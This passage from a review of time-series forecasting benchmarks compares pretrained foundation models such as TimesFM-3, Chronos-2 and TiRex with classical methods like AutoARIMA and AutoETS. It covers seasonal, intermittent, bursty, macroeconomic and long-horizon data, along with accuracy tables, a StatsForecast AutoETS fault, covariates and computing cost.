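| M4 hourly | 420 | 0.738 | 0.996 (AutoARIMA) |
| Influenza, weekly | 579 | 1.767 | 2.760 (AutoETS) |
| M3 monthly | 49 | 2.061 | 0.602 (AutoARIMA) |
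| Hospital, monthly | 50 | 1.218 | 0.831 (AutoETS) |
| Tourism, monthly | 145 | 1.364 | 1.108 (seasonal naive) |

Jerome and Simon recommend a zero-shot pretrained model when a seasonal series has fewer than 700 training values, and advise checking again as data accumulate. Ten datasets meet this condition, and the pretrained models were still ahead on six of them when all the data were used. These results may not apply to individual series, because the study averaged up to 200 series from each large collection into one, and the average sales of 50 products are smoother than the sales of any one product. The original Chronos had also trained on the weekly and hourly M4 series.

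Fine-tuning on so little data usually didn't help. LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, reduced the error by more than 5% on 3 of the 30 datasets and increased it by more than 5% on 11. The largest increase was 52%, on the weekly M4 series. Every dataset used the same training settings, so better settings might avoid some of these increases.

In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) tested models on two years of daily electricity consumption in a single home, data that no pretrained model could have seen. With 128 days of context and a 128-day horizon, a fine-tuned TimesFM had a mean absolute error of 4.49. SAMFormer, a small Transformer with fewer than 50,000 parameters trained from scratch, averaged 4.28 over five runs. They conclude that a small dedicated model can beat a large pretrained one.

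Their zero-shot results weaken this conclusion. With the same context and horizon but no fine-tuning, the errors were 4.63 for TimesFM, 6.91 for TimeGPT and 3.78 for TiRex. If the two experiments scored the same days, TiRex was 12% more accurate than SAMFormer without training on the home's data. The study includes no classical method, not even seasonal naive, so it cannot show whether any of these models forecast the home well.

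### Strong seasonality

With at least four full cycles of data, AutoARIMA was clearly the best method on the simulation's drifting seasonal pattern. Its MASE was 21 to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's at 48, 96 and 200 steps, and 4 to 12% lower on the exponential smoothing series. Ebrahim and colleagues also gave TimesFM-3 the month of the year as a covariate, so that it had the same information about the season, but its error rose in seven of eight cases.

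The same series exposed a fault in the StatsForecast version of AutoETS, a widely used baseline. At 96 steps, its MASE was 2.41, compared with 1.04 for AutoETS in the R package forecast, the reference implementation. The StatsForecast optimizer had set the weight for updating the seasonal pattern near zero, so the model kept using an outdated pattern. TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 1.12, which is 53% better than the StatsForecast result but 8% worse than the R result. The two libraries agreed closely in nearly all other cases where both chose a seasonal model, so the fault is occasional. But it could go unnoticed in benchmarks that run AutoETS from StatsForecast, as Chronos, GIFT-Eval and fev-bench do.

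Theta does fail on these series, and it also fails when run in R. It estimates one fixed seasonal pattern from the whole history, so its error on the drifting pattern grew from 1.94 at 48 steps to 4.16 at 200.

AutoARIMA's advantage shrank on real monthly data. Ebrahim and colleagues forecast the M4 sample from three cut-offs, and TimesFM-3's MASE of 0.914 was not significantly different from AutoARIMA's 0.923 or the combination's 0.907. They then scored forecasts for the official 18-month test period with the competition's metric, OWA, which allows comparison with the 2018 entries. OWA averages a percentage error and MASE, each relative to a seasonally adjusted naive forecast.

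| Method | OWA |
|---|---|
| FFORMA, second in M4 | 0.831 |
| Smyl's hybrid, the M4 winner | 0.848 |
| TiRex | 0.855 |
| SCUM, sixth in M4 | 0.858 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 |
| Combination of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 0.868 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.891 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.900 |
| Theta | 0.926 |

FFORMA combines forecasts using weights that a boosted-tree model chooses from the features of each series. FFORMA and three other M4 entries finished ahead of every pretrained model, and TimesFM-3 was level with the entries that had ranked fifth to seventh. The gaps are small, and a test on ranks found no significant difference between the best entry and TimesFM-3, TiRex, Chronos-2 or the simple combination. The sample contains only series with at least 120 training observations, which suits methods that estimate their parameters from one series. The M4 outcomes had been public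 for years before the pretrained models were released, which could favour those models.

In the break-even study, the pretrained models clearly outperformed older methods on hourly and half-hourly records of human activity. Their best MASE on pedestrian counts was 0.381, against 1.291 for the best older method, XGBoost. The corresponding figures were 0.337 and 0.740 on Australian electricity demand, and 0.429 and 0.698 on road traffic. These data have both daily and weekly cycles, which AutoETS and AutoARIMA cannot represent with one season. The study weakened these two methods further by giving them only 200 observations, about eight days of hourly data. XGBoost had default-style settings and at most the last 48 values as direct inputs. Stronger baselines would narrow the margins, but settings alone are unlikely to explain the pedestrian result, where the pretrained error was less than a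 third of XGBoost's.

Pretrained models did not always beat seasonal naive on strongly seasonal data, even at high frequency. On solar power measured every ten minutes, seasonal naive had a lower MASE (1.133) than the best pretrained model (1.339).

### Bursts and level shifts

The pretrained models' largest lead after release was on Wikipedia page views. A film premiere or a death can multiply a page's traffic overnight, and a method fitted only to that page has little basis for predicting how the traffic will fade. On daily page views, TimesFM-3's error was 26% lower than AutoARIMA's and 21% lower than that of N-BEATS, which was trained on the dataset.

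Familiarity with page views probably explains part of this. Google trained TimesFM on a very large collection of Wikipedia traffic that ends in late 2023. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models on each series. On average, the TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better than the Chronos models on the Wikipedia series and only 0.09 places better on all the others. Both families forecast the same series, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the gap.

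The effect is too small to explain all of the pretrained models' lead over classical methods. Chronos-2's error on daily page views was 6% above TimesFM-3's but 21% below AutoARIMA's. Chronos-2 may also have been trained on page views, a possibility Moghadasi and Ghaderi don't examine. Such familiarity helps when the series to be forecast resembles the training data, but it is a problem when someone uses results on Wikipedia traffic to predict accuracy on umbrella sales.

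On the simulated series with a sudden jump in level, TimesFM-3's advantage was in its prediction intervals. Point forecasts were close, with TimesFM-3 4 to 5% ahead of AutoETS at 48 and 96 steps and slightly behind at 24 and 200. The jump inflated the classical methods' noise estimates, so their 80% intervals contained at least 97% of outcomes. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and contained 83 to 89%. A shop whose sales rose permanently when a competitor closed would carry much less safety stock if it used TimesFM-3's intervals.

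AutoETS had a quantile loss of around $10^{14}$ on the daily and weekly page-view series because the fitted models diverged and produced extreme and even negative quantiles. Its point forecasts stayed finite, so a table with only MASE would not show this failure.

### Intermittent demand

In the simulated spare-part series, 70% of periods had no demand. TimesFM-3's MASE was 22 to 27% below that of the best automatic classical method at every length. This looks like a clear win, but a forecast of zero for every period had an even lower MASE:

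| Forecast | MASE | Root mean squared scaled error | Quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 | None |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 | 0.288–0.325 |
| TimesFM-3, average of its nine quantiles | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 | 0.288–0.325 |
| Average and quantiles of the history | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 | 0.282–0.314 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.924–0.996 | 0.698–0.765 | 0.341–0.380 |

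The ranges cover the four lengths. A shop that based its orders on TimesFM-3's median forecast would persistently run out of stock. Averaging the model's nine quantiles gives an almost unbiased forecast, with about the same squared error as the plain average of past demand.

TimesFM-3's probabilistic forecasts were about 15% better than those of the automatic classical methods, whose bell-shaped distributions put some probability on negative demand. Quantiles of past demand were slightly better than TimesFM-3 at every length. Chronos-2, Chronos-Bolt, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 performed similarly to TimesFM-3. The generated demand was independent from one period to the next, which is the best case for methods that only summarize the history. If demand for a part comes in clusters, a pretrained model might benefit from the order of the values, but this experiment did not test that.

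### Long horizons and steady growth

TimesFM-3's protection against large errors held for about two years of monthly forecasts. Ebrahim and colleagues regenerated the nine processes with a horizon of 48 steps and compared the worst ratios, leaving out the process that levels off:

| Steps ahead | TimesFM-3 | AutoARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 1.31 | 2.11 |
| 13–24 | 1.39 | 1.60 |
| 25–48 | 1.80 | 1.41 |

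In the typical case, TimesFM-3 remained slightly closer to the best method even at steps 25 to 48. It did much worse on the process that levels off. In the longest series, growth had flattened near 200 when the forecast began. By step 48, TimesFM-3's average forecast had fallen to 128, TimesFM-2.5's to 98 and Chronos-2's to 146. TimesFM-3's MASE over the whole horizon was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for AutoARIMA and 1.11 for repeating the last value.

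*Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar tendency on SimpleTimeBench, a set of 28 simple generated processes such as straight lines, sine waves and random walks. Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto pulled their forecasts towards the historical average and underestimated exponential growth. This pull would also explain the decline from the plateau, since the earlier values of that series were much lower, though Ebrahim and colleagues could not establish the cause.

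Further training can correct the exponential failure. Chronos-2 improved by more than 50% on several measures after Ghoroghchian and colleagues fine-tuned it on exponential series alone. When they fine-tuned it on all 28 processes together, the median improvement in percentage error was only 4.6%, and forecasts for some processes improved while others got worse. They suspect that the architecture limits the model, but acknowledge that longer or different training might have worked.

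Long horizons are not a general weakness of pretrained models. On TS-Arena, Chronos-Bolt's error was 30% below seasonal naive's for quarter-hourly forecasts one day (96 steps) ahead, and 20% below for hourly forecasts three days ahead. These series repeat strongly, so a model that continues the cycle does well at any horizon. When a series plateaus or grows steadily, the model has to predict where the level is going.

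### Exchange rates and macroeconomic series

No method has an advantage when the last value is nearly the best possible forecast. On 29 exchange rates against the euro in January 2026, the average ranks of the 13 methods, including seasonal naive, did not differ significantly. In the break-even study, seasonal naive had a lower MASE on exchange rates (1.615) than the best pretrained model (1.742).

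Other economic series are more predictable, but this did not help pretrained models on the newest data. Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 101 monthly American indicators for January 2025 to June 2026 from the previous 20 years of data. AutoARIMA had the lowest average MASE at 0.540, followed by TiRex and the combination at 0.556, Chronos-2 at 0.593 and TimesFM-3 at 0.607. Seasonal naive was far behind at 0.896. TimesFM-3's median error was close to AutoARIMA's, 0.426 against 0.411, but its average was worse because it extended recent movements too far on a few series, such as the interest-rate cuts of 2024. The tests found no significant difference between TimesFM-3 and any classical method except seasonal naive.

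This result is less favourable to Chronos-2 than the macroeconomic comparison by Carriero and colleagues, in which the model had the lowest median error at every horizon. Their test period ended in 2019, well before Chronos-2 was trained, so hindsight could explain the difference. The new test's single cut-off date and use of raw levels could also explain it.

### Many related series and leading indicators

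In the post-release test, networks trained on all of a dataset's series narrowed the pretrained models' lead considerably. N-BEATS was within 5% of the best pretrained model on weather and within 1% on air quality, where AutoARIMA's error was 14% higher than the pretrained model's. On page views, these networks were still 11 to 21% behind.

LightGBM did much worse. Its MASE on weekly page views was 3.77, more than twice seasonal naive's, which suggests that its features or settings did not suit series whose level changes. The test is therefore weak evidence about well-prepared boosted trees. The simulation and the break-even study can't provide better evidence, because the simulated series are unrelated to each other and Jerome and Simon's averaging left XGBoost with a single series per dataset.

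One series can also help predict another, as the water level at an upstream gauge does for a gauge downstream. Ghoroghchian and colleagues tested whether models use such leading indicators. In their generated data, the covariate was an exact copy of the target shifted earlier in time, so it contained the target's future values. On random walks, adding this covariate reduced Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times the error of repeating the last value.

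They then compared Chronos-2 with DLinear, which they trained on each dataset, on two real series:

| Data and leading indicator | DLinear, without | DLinear, with | Chronos-2, without | Chronos-2, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware River flow, from a gauge about 14 hours upstream | 8.82 | 6.69 | 7.16 | 6.74 |
| NVIDIA share price, from its own future values | 11.29 | 4.29 | 10.56 | 9.90 |

The river test is the realistic case, and the two models performed equally well on it. DLinear needed training and the upstream gauge to reach that accuracy, while Chronos-2 nearly reached it from the downstream gauge alone. The share-price test is artificial, because nobody has tomorrow's price, but it shows that Chronos-2 can miss a relationship that a model with 840 parameters learns in minutes. Fev-bench found that covariates cut Chronos-2's error by about 10%, mostly with inputs known for the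 forecast period, such as a promotion calendar. A leading indicator that the chain observes only up to today, such as web searches for umbrellas, is more like the upstream gauge.

### Cost against accuracy

Moghadasi and Ghaderi timed every method on the same machine, including the time to load each model. The median times per series were:

| Method | Seconds per series |
|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt, small | 0.013 |
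| Chronos-2 | 0.018 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.027 |
| Theta | 0.043 |
| N-BEATS | 0.063 |
| AutoETS | 0.136 |
| AutoARIMA | 3.848 |

AutoARIMA is the only method here that is both slow and less accurate on these data, since the best pretrained model beat it in all seven groups. It took about 5 times as long as a pretrained model on weekly series and about 2,700 times as long on hourly weather. Theta is faster than AutoARIMA, but all six pretrained models were more accurate than it in five groups, and all except TimesFM-2.5 were also faster than Theta.

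A graphics card helps but is not always necessary. Ebrahim and colleagues timed TimesFM-3 at 47 milliseconds per series on an ordinary processor, about twice as long as on a consumer graphics card. The model takes up about 1.3 GB of memory however many series it forecasts, while a classical method stores a few parameters per series.

Energy use differs among pretrained models. Guibert, Pasquier and colleagues (2026) measured ten of them in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models on their Accuracy and Energy Consumption*, using school and Swiss weather data with a context of 512 steps and a horizon of 64. Accuracy depended strongly on the dataset, while efficiency depended mainly on the architecture. A forecaster can therefore compare energy use once but has to compare accuracy on each kind of data.

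### Predicting which method will win

Three of these studies tried to link simple features of the data to the results, which would help in choosing a method, but failed. Jerome and Simon trained a classifier on series length, seasonal strength, noise and autocorrelation to predict whether and when older methods catch up. It was right for 40% of datasets, while always predicting that they never catch up would have been right for 53%. Ebrahim and colleagues tried to predict TimesFM-3's advantage on each M4 series from the ten most similar simulated series, but the correlation between prediction and result was 0.06. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that neither the strength of seasonality nor the regularity of the signal explained where pretrained models gained most.

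Hyndman recommends running rolling-origin tests on one's own series instead of relying on a vendor's leaderboard or a public one. Jerome and Simon suggest a quicker pilot that trains the older methods on 5 to 10% of the data, but this can pick the wrong method. On their series of COVID-19 deaths, 10% of the data was too little to fit any of the older methods, but with all of the data, AutoARIMA had a lower error than the pretrained models. The pilot also saves little time, since all 8,100 runs of their study took about four hours on one graphics card and one hour on a processor.
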